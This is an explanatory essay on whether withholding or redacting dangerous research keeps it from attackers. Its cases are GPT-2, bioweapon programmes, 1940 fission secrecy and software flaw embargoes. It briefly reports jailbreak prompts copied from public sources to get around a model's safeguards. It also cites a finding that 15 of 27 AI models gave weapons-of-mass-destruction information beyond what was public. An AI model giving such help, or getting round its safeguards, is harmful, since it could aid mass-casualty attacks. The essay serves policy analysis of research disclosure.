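Security conferences have begun to demand more on ethics. Happe and Cito list six leading ones that set ethics requirements in 2026 and can reject papers that ignore them. Two require a separate ethics section, which only 37% of the 54 papers had. Happe and Cito expect authors to meet most of the new rules by describing risks without reducing them. Authors flagged at ICLR responded similarly, mostly by changing their wording.

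### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

Lent and colleagues count missing code as a shortcoming because defenders need it to test their systems, whereas Happe and Cito count it as a countermeasure if a paper's authors withheld it for security. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) offers a way to decide which view is right in a given case.

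They start from the premise that a publication can help both attackers and defenders, so they ask which side gains more. If the premise is right, showing that a paper would help some attacker isn't enough to justify withholding it. However, the comparison covers only misuse. Publishing also lets other scientists check a result and build on it, which might justify releasing a paper that slightly favours attackers.

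How much attackers gain from publication depends on whether they can use the knowledge and whether they would have obtained it anyway, for instance by discovering it themselves. Two students copied GPT-2, but they had free computing from Google and a reason to spend months on the project. A spammer with neither might well have waited for the official release, so the students' success is weak evidence that withholding the model achieved little.

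Defenders also have to find a solution and put it into practice. Publication helps them more if it prompts more people to work on the problem and if a good solution exists and is easy to spread. Carlini similarly argues for openness on the grounds that no single organisation can make AI secure, so researchers have to learn from one another's findings. But more research doesn't help much when the problem has no good solution. For example, GPT-2's text remained hard to detect however many people worked on it.

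These conditions often favour publishing flaws in ordinary software. The maker can write a patch and send it to every user, and attackers might have found the flaw without help. Shevlane and Dafoe argue that AI researchers have borrowed this conclusion from computer security without checking that it applies to AI. Some misuse of AI exploits people instead of programs. For example, a convincing imitation of someone's voice works because listeners trust what they hear, and a software patch can't change that.

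One objection is that publication is risky even for software flaws. Lent and colleagues cite a finding that attackers used more than half of widely exploited flaws within a day of disclosure. Security researchers therefore tell the maker first and publish later, instead of publishing at once or keeping quiet. Another objection is that some AI hazards can be patched. The protein researchers needed to reach only the companies that screen DNA orders, and those companies could update their software. Shevlane and Dafoe accept that the balance between helping attackers and helping defenders varies between fields, but it also varies considerably within AI.

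| | GPT-2 | Toxic molecules | AI-designed proteins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could others get there without the publication? | Yes, and several did | Probably, using public tools and data | Possibly, but no other group is known to have done so |
| Was there a good defence? | No, detectors were too unreliable | No single one | Yes, better screening software |
| Could the defence spread easily? | No, every website would have needed it | Not clear | Yes, through the screening companies |
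| What the answers favour | A short delay, for study | Publishing the warning without the details | A delay until the fix is in place |

The last row is a judgment, and someone else could fill it in differently. The framework lists the right questions but doesn't assign weights to the answers, and before publication most of the answers are guesses. OpenAI and the Brown students could both have used it in 2019 and still disagreed about whether to release GPT-2.

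### How long a secret lasts when several groups are looking

A withheld result stays secret only until another group finds and publishes it. Suppose each rival group would need five years on average to do so and is equally likely to succeed at any moment. The secret would then last an average of five years divided by the number of rivals, or one year with five rivals and three months with 20. The real wait could be shorter, because groups tend to reach a result at around the same time once the necessary data or computing power becomes available.

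Rivals may also choose to withhold a result, as most did with GPT-2, but the more rivals have it, the more likely it is that one will release it. If five groups have a result and each independently has a 20% chance of releasing it, the chance that at least one will is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%.

Competing companies can reach the same result within days of each other, as a harmless example from October 2026 shows. For decades, computer scientists had relied on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the assumption that the time needed to solve a basic logic problem called 3-SAT grows exponentially with the problem's size. On 26 October, OpenAI released an AI-generated, computer-checked proof that the hypothesis is false, which The New York Times covered in *How AI just blew up a key tenet of computer science* (2026). Anthropic posted its own refutation, *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), and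 stated that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm on 16 October with no human input. Withholding OpenAI's proof would therefore not have kept the main idea from a competitor, which already had it ten days before OpenAI published.

The computer scientist Lance Fortnow reported in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) that other researchers posted simpler proofs within days. They had the full proof to work from, but even a bare announcement would have helped them, because a lot of earlier work had assumed that the hypothesis was true. Knowing that something is possible saves rivals the time they would have spent trying to prove the opposite, so a dangerous result would help them even if it were published with its details removed.

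This was a famous problem, and at least two leading AI companies had used their models to work on it. In a neglected area, there may be no rivals pursuing a dangerous result, which would explain why the protein finding stayed secret for two years. Withholding is most useful for results that nobody else is looking for, but researchers often can't tell whether they have rivals. OpenAI noted in 2019 that discussing unreleased work with other groups was difficult because the conversations involved proprietary systems and it was unclear whom to approach.

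### Research that nobody submits

Much of the research at leading AI companies never goes to a conference, a journal or a preprint server. Carlini said that Anthropic publishes its safety research but not its work on training the best models and designing products. The advances in general capability that might worry reviewers most are therefore among those they are least likely to see.

Malicious actors can't read an unpublished training method unless someone leaks or steals it, so it isn't a false negative in the usual sense. But they may still benefit from the method when the company releases a model trained with it. The company's decision about who can use the model then serves the same purpose as screening a paper.

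In May 2026, Anthropic warned that its Mythos model had rapidly found thousands of flaws in widely used software, and it limited the full version to a small group of trusted partners. In June it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and kept Mythos 5 restricted. Within days, Sherwood News reported, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to both models, and the company switched them off for everyone. Officials had cited a possible way around Fable's safeguards that Anthropic considered minor. By November, according to Anthropic's announcement of the two newer models, a new version of Fable was on general release, and organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for the matching version of Mythos.

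NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, proposes something similar for biology in *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools*. Developers would give each tool a risk level and check that users of the riskier ones were legitimate. The framework would depend on developers assessing their tools first. Bettelheim and Owens (2026) report in *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* that researchers at Johns Hopkins, Stanford and other universities have warned that developers often release new biological models without even a basic safety assessment.

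## Whether withholding ever changed what malicious actors obtained

Nobody has documented a case in which redacting or delaying a life-science paper stopped an attacker. Terrorist groups that tried to make biological weapons failed mainly because they lacked dangerous strains, laboratory skill and competent organisation, so withholding details from a journal article would have made little difference to them. The better evidence that secrecy can hold back an adversary comes from the physicists who stopped publishing on nuclear fission in 1940 and from software makers who keep flaws secret until they have a fix.

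### The four conditions for counterfactual uptake

Counterfactual uptake, in which a malicious actor gets help from a paper that it could not have got elsewhere, happens only if four things are true:

- The actor looks for information of this kind.
- The actor finds the paper.
- The actor has the skill, materials and organisation to use it.
- The actor has no substitute, such as an older paper, a hired specialist or an experiment of its own.

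Groups that are better able to use a paper also tend to be better able to work out what it omits. A government laboratory that can follow a difficult paper can probably also work out a missing step. A small group without scientists can't work out the step, but it probably can't follow the paper either. Withholding matters most for groups in between, which can use a result but couldn't reach it alone.

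Suppose 100 hostile groups have found a paper. Ten are strong, each with a 90% chance of being able to use it but only a 10% chance of having no substitute. The other 90 are weak, each with a 2% chance of being able to use it and a 90% chance of having no substitute. On average, about 2.5 groups would gain something they could not have got elsewhere. Multiplying the average chances across all 100 groups would give almost nine, which is too high because the groups most able to use the paper are also the most likely to have a substitute.

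AI assistance changes both numbers. If it raised the weak groups' chance of using the paper from 2% to 10%, about nine groups would gain. But the same assistant might supply whatever the paper left out. If that cut the weak groups' chance of having no substitute from 90% to 50%, the number of groups that gain would fall to about 5.4. AI can therefore make dangerous papers more useful to attackers and make withholding them less effective.

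### Why successes leave so little evidence

An attacker who gives up because a detail is missing may never learn which paper it was withheld from, and has no reason to tell anyone. To prove that withholding worked, investigators would need evidence such as a captured notebook showing that a group looked for a missing passage, failed to find it and abandoned the project for that reason. Petro reports in *Intelligence Support to the Life Science Community* that in 2002 the National Academies removed a chapter from a study of agricultural bioterrorism because it might help people with bad intentions. There is no obvious way to find out whether anyone with such intentions ever wanted to read it.

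There have also been few opportunities to see withholding work. Bleek, in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo*, counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make biological weapons and spread them through the air: Aum Shinrikyo's and the American anthrax letters of 2001. Al-Qaeda's programme, which never got that far, was a third serious attempt. Even if withholding papers could stop one serious attempt in four, there would be a 42% chance that it would stop none of three. All three took place before the journal editors' statement of 2003, so none tested the screening that followed.

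The lack of known attacks based on a published paper is equally weak evidence that publishing is safe. Papers may be of little use to attackers, governments may have kept the relevant cases secret, or too few groups may have tried to use them.

### Aum Shinrikyo had money and scientists

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and Leighton, 2011) is the fullest account of Aum's weapons work and draws on interviews with cult members, some of them on death row. The cult had about 10,000 members in Japan by 1995 and spent millions of dollars on unconventional weapons. The head of its biological programme had done doctoral research in virology, and another senior member was a physician.

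The cult's biological weapons harmed nobody, as far as anyone knows, and members who accidentally exposed themselves to the products did not fall ill. This is probably because the cult never had a dangerous strain of either bacterium it worked with. It avoided ordering from legitimate collections because it feared investigators could trace the purchase.

Aum may have come close to using published research. Two members said they knew their anthrax strain was harmless and planned to make it lethal by genetic engineering, and other scientists had already published similar work. But Bleek says there is no concrete evidence that the cult had the necessary materials, and that the task was almost certainly beyond its members. Aum would still have ended up with a harmless product if journals had withheld that work.

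The cult faced several other obstacles to a successful attack, so removing any one would probably not have been enough. The cult created some of them itself. Bleek blames its bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty of the work, and warns that a later group might be more competent.

Aum did better with chemistry, and its nerve agent killed 13 people on the Tokyo subway in 1995. According to CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011), Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary who led the study, explained at its launch that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can follow a recipe. Written methods therefore help attackers more in some fields than in others, and withholding them should matter more in those fields.

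Chemical weapons were hard to make well, even for the Islamic State. The group once ruled more people than live in New York City and recruited some 40,000 foreign militants, but it produced only crude or weak chemical weapons, according to the terrorism analyst Peter Bergen in CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published at the US Military Academy.

### Al-Qaeda looked in the journals

Al-Qaeda looked for scientific papers. In 2001 the journalist Alan Cullison bought two computers in Kabul that had reportedly come from the office of the group's military chief. They contained an April 1999 message from Ayman al-Zawahiri, a senior leader of the group, which René Pita and Rohan Gunaratna quote in CTC Sentinel's *Revisiting al-Qa`ida's Anthrax Program*. Al-Zawahiri had read most of a book on biological weapons. He attached a list of works he had found through it, including articles in *Science*,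 *The Journal of Immunology* and *The New England Journal of Medicine*, and hoped someone could obtain them.

Ayman al-Zawahiri wrote that finding a specialist was "the fastest, safest, and cheapest way". Al-Qaeda took on Abdur Rauf Ahmed, a Pakistani microbiologist who travelled to Europe and visited a high-security laboratory. Ahmed wrote back that he had failed to get a dangerous strain and needed more money. The programme had started with between $2,000 and $4,000. Al-Zawahiri dismissed him in 2000. Ahmed's successor, who had a bachelor's degree in science, had to abandon the laboratory when American-led forces invaded Afghanistan in 2001.

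The Belfer Center at Harvard gives a more alarming account, describing a sophisticated project that al-Zawahiri ran personally. A US government commission concluded in 2005 that the programme had been further ahead than intelligence agencies had estimated. These views are compatible with what Pita and Gunaratna describe, because a project can have a determined leader and a promising laboratory but still lack the bacterium.

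Some later writers overstate the journals' importance. RAND's *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (2025) states that al-Zawahiri replicated methods from the three journals' articles and that the open literature entirely guided the effort. The message, as quoted, shows only that he wanted the articles. Rauf's trips to Europe and search for a strain suggest that the published literature was not enough.

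At a meeting of scientists and security experts in January 2003, the security analyst Gerald Epstein proposed testing a worrying paper by asking whether its authors would like it to be "found in a cave in Afghanistan with sections highlighted in yellow". The question, which Petro reports, is a good way to make scientists think about hostile readers, but a highlighted paper shows only that someone looked for it and found it. Searchers found journal articles on biological weapons at al-Qaeda sites near Kandahar, but the group had no such weapon.

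### State programmes had other sources

Iraq also began with published literature. Smithson reports in *Factors in illicit bioweapons programs* that one of the first acts of the scientist who took over its biological research in 1984 was to order a survey based on publications from a Stockholm peace research institute. Iraq then bought strains from foreign culture collections and equipment from European companies, and sent two people to a scientific conference in Britain. About 500 people worked on the programme.

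Withholding one paper would hardly have stopped Iraq, which had trained microbiologists and many suppliers. It had more trouble with equipment and with dispersing the agents it made. When it could not buy some large machines abroad, it took them from its own civilian plants. United Nations inspectors later judged that it had been years away from mastering important parts of dispersal. Tighter controls on sales of strains and machines would probably have hindered it more than editors could have by withholding papers.

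The Soviet Union had far more skill. Its programme employed about 65,000 people and recruited from the best universities, and Western scientists who later visited some of the sites marvelled at the work done there. If a Western result had been withheld, a Soviet laboratory could often have produced its own. The programme's worst problems were organisational and financial. Managers told new recruits not to talk to scientists in neighbouring laboratories, which must have slowed the spread of know-how. Funding cuts in the early 1990s stopped work on the most novel agents before anyone produced them as weapons.

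| Programme | Did it look for published science? | Main obstacles | Would withholding a paper have changed the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aum Shinrikyo | Possibly | No dangerous strain, poor technique | Very unlikely |
| Al-Qaeda | Yes | No strain, little money, few specialists | Unlikely |
| Iraq | Yes | Equipment and dispersal | Unlikely, given its other sources |
| Soviet Union | Probably, since it set out to use the latest biotechnology | Secrecy within the programme, then lack of money | A delay at most |

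The last column is a judgment, and it covers only ordinary papers of the time. A paper that solved a group's hardest problem could have mattered more.

### Whether a paper can pass on a skill

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2012), in *Barriers to bioweapons*, disputes the common belief that knowledge about biological weapons spreads easily. Her argument concerns tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people gain by doing a task and have trouble writing down. A paper may list the steps of an experiment without explaining what a healthy culture looks like or how to tell that a step has gone wrong. People usually learn such things by working beside someone who already knows them. In a large project, the know-how is also divided among many people, so hiring one of them isn't enough. Members of a secret programme also can't ask outsiders for help.

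If she is right, novices gain little from a dangerous paper, and an editor who removes its most technical details mainly affects experts. Experts are also the people most likely to be able to work out what was removed.

The reply is that AI models can now supply some kinds of tacit knowledge and help users troubleshoot in real time by video and audio, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) describes a test of tacit knowledge. The company and a biosecurity consultancy wrote unpublished multiple-choice questions whose answers were meant to be known only to people who worked in the field or had tried the procedure. Every model tested scored above 63%, the score of a PhD-level expert at the 80th percentile, but none scored above the experts' consensus score of 80%. Much supposedly tacit knowledge must therefore be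 written down somewhere, or models can infer it from written sources.

Experiments with people give a less consistent picture. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, language models helped novices a lot overall, but not on every task. On one set of long-form virology questions, novices with models scored 0.53 and those with only the internet scored 0.58, which is no real difference.

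*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) randomly assigned 153 novices to work on a series of biology tasks in a physical laboratory, with or without language models. Four of the 77 people with models completed the core sequence, compared with five of the 76 without. The models did help with growing cells, which took the people who had them less time and fewer attempts. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single language model, which fits the idea that people learn manual skills best by watching.

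So few people finished the trial that it could easily have missed a moderate benefit, and today's models are considerably stronger than those of mid-2025. The participants were also novices, who are probably not the people for whom withholding matters most. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), which reviews this research, calls the evidence on laboratory tasks mixed and cites an analysis arguing that tacit-knowledge barriers are overstated. It adds that experts in neighbouring fields may use AI to fill gaps in their knowledge. A chemist who needs some microbiology is a more worrying reader of a dangerous paper than someone with no laboratory experience.

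None of these experiments tested redaction itself. Researchers could test it by giving teams a harmless laboratory task with either the full method or a redacted one, and letting half the teams in each group use AI. If redaction slowed only the teams without AI, the AI would be supplying the missing details.

Tacit knowledge offers less protection against misuse when an AI paper comes with working code. A program does much the same thing for whoever runs it, so its user needs far less of the author's skill. Withholding the code could therefore deny an attacker more than withholding a laboratory method would, at least until someone else writes a similar program.

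### The physicists' silence of 1940

Before the United States entered the Second World War, American physicists studying nuclear fission voluntarily stopped publishing their results for fear of helping a German bomb project. According to Petro, a committee of the National Academy of Sciences and the National Research Council began looking in 1940 for ways to restrict such papers, and later got scientific journals to cooperate.

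An earlier attempt had failed. In early 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard, then in New York, asked colleagues abroad to hold back results suggesting that a chain reaction was possible. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, as Spencer Weart recounts in *Scientists with a Secret* (1976). One of the Paris papers appeared that April, and German physicists alerted their government to the military potential of fission the same month.

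The most important result withheld in 1940 was that sufficiently pure graphite would work in the reactors physicists were planning, which needed a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many of them. Szilard and Enrico Fermi learned this from measurements at Columbia University. Fermi wanted to publish, but Szilard and others persuaded him not to. In Germany, the physicist Walther Bothe made a similar measurement in 1941, but his sample contained impurities, and he found that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The German project relied instead on heavy water, which was scarce and came mainly from a single plant in Norway that the Allies later sabotaged and bombed.

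Many accounts conclude that Szilard's secrecy kept Germany from building a reactor, since the Columbia figures would have exposed Bothe's mistake. The historian Mark Walker disputes this in *German National Socialism and the Quest for Nuclear Power* (1989). Another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, had recognised the problem of impurities. Army officials knew that purer graphite might work, but they thought it would cost too much to make when Norway could supply heavy water. By early 1942 the army had also concluded that nuclear weapons would not come in time to decide the war.

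Walker's account makes it hard to credit the secrecy with stopping a German bomb, which would have needed an industrial effort that Germany never made. The secrecy could still have had a smaller effect. Hanle warned officials that pure graphite might work, but a paper by Fermi would have shown that it did, and officials might then have thought it worth the cost. The German physicists read American journals and had the skill to use the result. This is a stronger case for withholding than any of the biological ones, because the only real doubt is whether Hanle's work was an adequate substitute for Fermi's paper.

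Several circumstances helped. Petro notes that the field was young and that its expertise was concentrated in a few talented people, whom the government could soon support in secret laboratories. Many of them had fled fascist Europe and were already convinced of the danger. They also had one obvious rival, which was close enough to the same result for a single measurement to matter. But a rival that close will often find the answer independently, and in this case secrecy remained useful only because Bothe's sample was impure.

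The life sciences now have tens of thousands of researchers in many countries, and Petro thinks that general restrictions on them would be impractical and could hold back new vaccines. Secrets are probably even harder to keep in AI, judging by how quickly other groups reproduced GPT-2. A few companies working on the same unpublished technique would be more like the physicists, but they compete with one another and have no common enemy.

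### Software flaws, where attackers' timing shows

Software security is the field where outsiders can best see what attackers do with published information, because attacks leave traces on computers and researchers run decoy servers to catch them. Researchers who report a flaw to the software's maker usually agree to an embargo, keeping the details private while the maker prepares a fix. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, usually allows 90 days. The details become public once users can protect themselves or the deadline passes.

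Attackers respond strongly to disclosure. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş examined data from 11 million computers and identified 18 software flaws that attackers had used before the public knew of them. These early attacks lasted 312 days on average and mostly hit few targets. After disclosure, the number of attacks rose by a factor of 2 to 100,000. Some of that increase might have happened anyway as the attackers' tools spread, but such large jumps are good evidence that most attackers had been waiting for someone else to find the flaw.

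An embargo does not stop attackers who already know about a flaw. *How Low Can You Go?* (2024), from Google's security company Mandiant, reported on 138 flaws that became public in 2023 and that attackers were known to have used. Attackers had used 97 of them before a fix was available. For the others, the average time from fix to first attack was five days, down from 63 days in 2018 and 2019. The embargo is therefore useful mainly for preparing a fix, which users then have to install quickly.

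Most disclosed security flaws attract no known attack, though attackers need only a few good ones. Clubic reported in *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (November 2026) that the share used by attackers had stayed near 1.4%, even as the number of recorded flaws passed 100,000. If malicious users exploited a similar share of dangerous AI papers, a venue would have to withhold about 70 papers to keep one from being misused.

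How long a software flaw can stay secret depends on how often others find it. In *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND studied more than 200 undisclosed flaws and their exploits, and estimated that outsiders found about 5.7% of such flaws in a year. At that rate, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw during a 90-day embargo is about 1.4%. AI has since made finding flaws much easier. If rediscovery now happens ten times as fast, the chance is about one in seven.

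Fixes for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, came out on 21 October 2026. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, The Next Web reported in *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (October 2026). An embargo on the flaws had partly failed, and word leaked early, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026). Many people feared that attackers with AI would exploit the flaws before sites were patched. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites.

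SC Media UK reported in *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (October 2026) that by 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but nobody had reported mass exploitation. The successful attacks show that hostile people wanted the flaws and could use them within days. Fast patching and the restrictions on access may have prevented wider attacks, or the attackers may have needed more time. A rumour of a flaw helps attackers work out where to look, but it also gives defenders a reason to hurry, and the defenders seem to have stayed ahead of the attackers in those first five days.

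A dangerous biology paper rarely comes with anything like a software patch. The paper on AI-designed proteins was an exception, but withholding the H5N1 research for another six months would not have produced a comparable fix.

### What criminals take from AI research

AI companies' published reports on hostile users contain little sign that criminals work from research papers. The closest example comes from OpenAI, which reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024) that a hacking group linked to China had used its models to translate technical papers. OpenAI did not say what the papers were about. In *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (2025), Google reported that hostile users had tried to get around its model's safeguards with prompts copied from public sources, usually with minor changes and without success. Some of those prompts may have originated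 in research, but people also share them on forums and social media.

Terrorists' use of AI seems similarly practical. Bergen cites a July 2026 study in which Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a Nigerian militant group. They had used AI to plan attacks and design explosives after members of the Islamic State trained them in person. This face-to-face training fits the tacit-knowledge argument.

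Someone who wants help may find it easier to ask a model than to read a paper. Bergen reports that the nonprofit Tech Against Terrorism asked 27 AI models about weapons of mass destruction and found that 15 gave information beyond what was publicly available. A third gave what the nonprofit called "real assistance". Redacting one paper does little if a model can reconstruct the missing part from others. Redaction may help if the paper was the only source, because the detail then stays out of the data companies use to train new models.

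Company reports are also a poor place to look for misuse of published research. A criminal who downloads the code from an AI paper and runs it on a private computer leaves no trace in OpenAI's or Google's records. Security firms could search captured malware for code copied from published research projects. A match would show that criminals had used a paper's code, but not whether they could have managed without it.

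Bergen also offers a reason why many attackers never look for scientific papers. A gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people at an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The anthrax letters, which the FBI attributed to one of the country's leading biological weapons researchers, killed five. Attackers can use guns and vehicles instead of a biological weapon, and withholding research does not affect their access to either.

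### When warnings attract attention

Al-Zawahiri's message of 1999 is also the best-known evidence of an attention hazard. He wrote of biological weapons that "we only became aware of them when the enemy drew our attention to them". He said the enemy did this by repeatedly worrying in public about how easy the weapons were to make. Pita and Gunaratna suggest he may have been thinking of William Cohen, the US defense secretary, who in 1997 held up a bag of sugar on television to show how little anthrax it would take to kill half of Washington.

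George Tenet, the CIA director at the time, later attributed al-Qaeda's interest to Aum's subway attack instead. Both explanations could be true, and al-Zawahiri may have exaggerated. But he was writing privately to a colleague and had no obvious reason to invent the remark. The warnings probably added to the group's interest, but they did not give it the means to make a weapon.

Publicity had a similar effect on the Soviet Union. Smithson lists American publications about the potential of biological weapons among the things that led Moscow to expand its programme after the Second World War, along with the discovery that the United States, Britain and Canada had been developing such weapons together. By contrast, Aum's leader, Shoko Asahara, decided after repeated failures that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time, according to Bleek.

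In these cases, general warnings drew the attention, not a journal's decision to withhold a particular paper. Restricting a paper can reveal more than a general warning because it singles out one result as worth having. The H5N1 dispute, for example, showed hostile readers which details the NSABB considered most dangerous.

Withholding every paper on a subject can reveal that the subject is important. Papers on fission disappeared from American and British journals, which denied Germany a measurement, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed their absence. As David Holloway relates in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Flerov concluded that the work had become secret and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet bomb project. Soviet spies were already reporting on the Western effort, so the missing papers were not Moscow's only clue.

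A venue that withholds a paper can reduce this risk by keeping its reasons confidential and not labelling papers as dangerous. Tens of thousands of papers appear on arXiv every month, so hardly anyone would notice a missing one. People would be more likely to notice, as Flerov did, if a well-known team suddenly stopped publishing on a subject.
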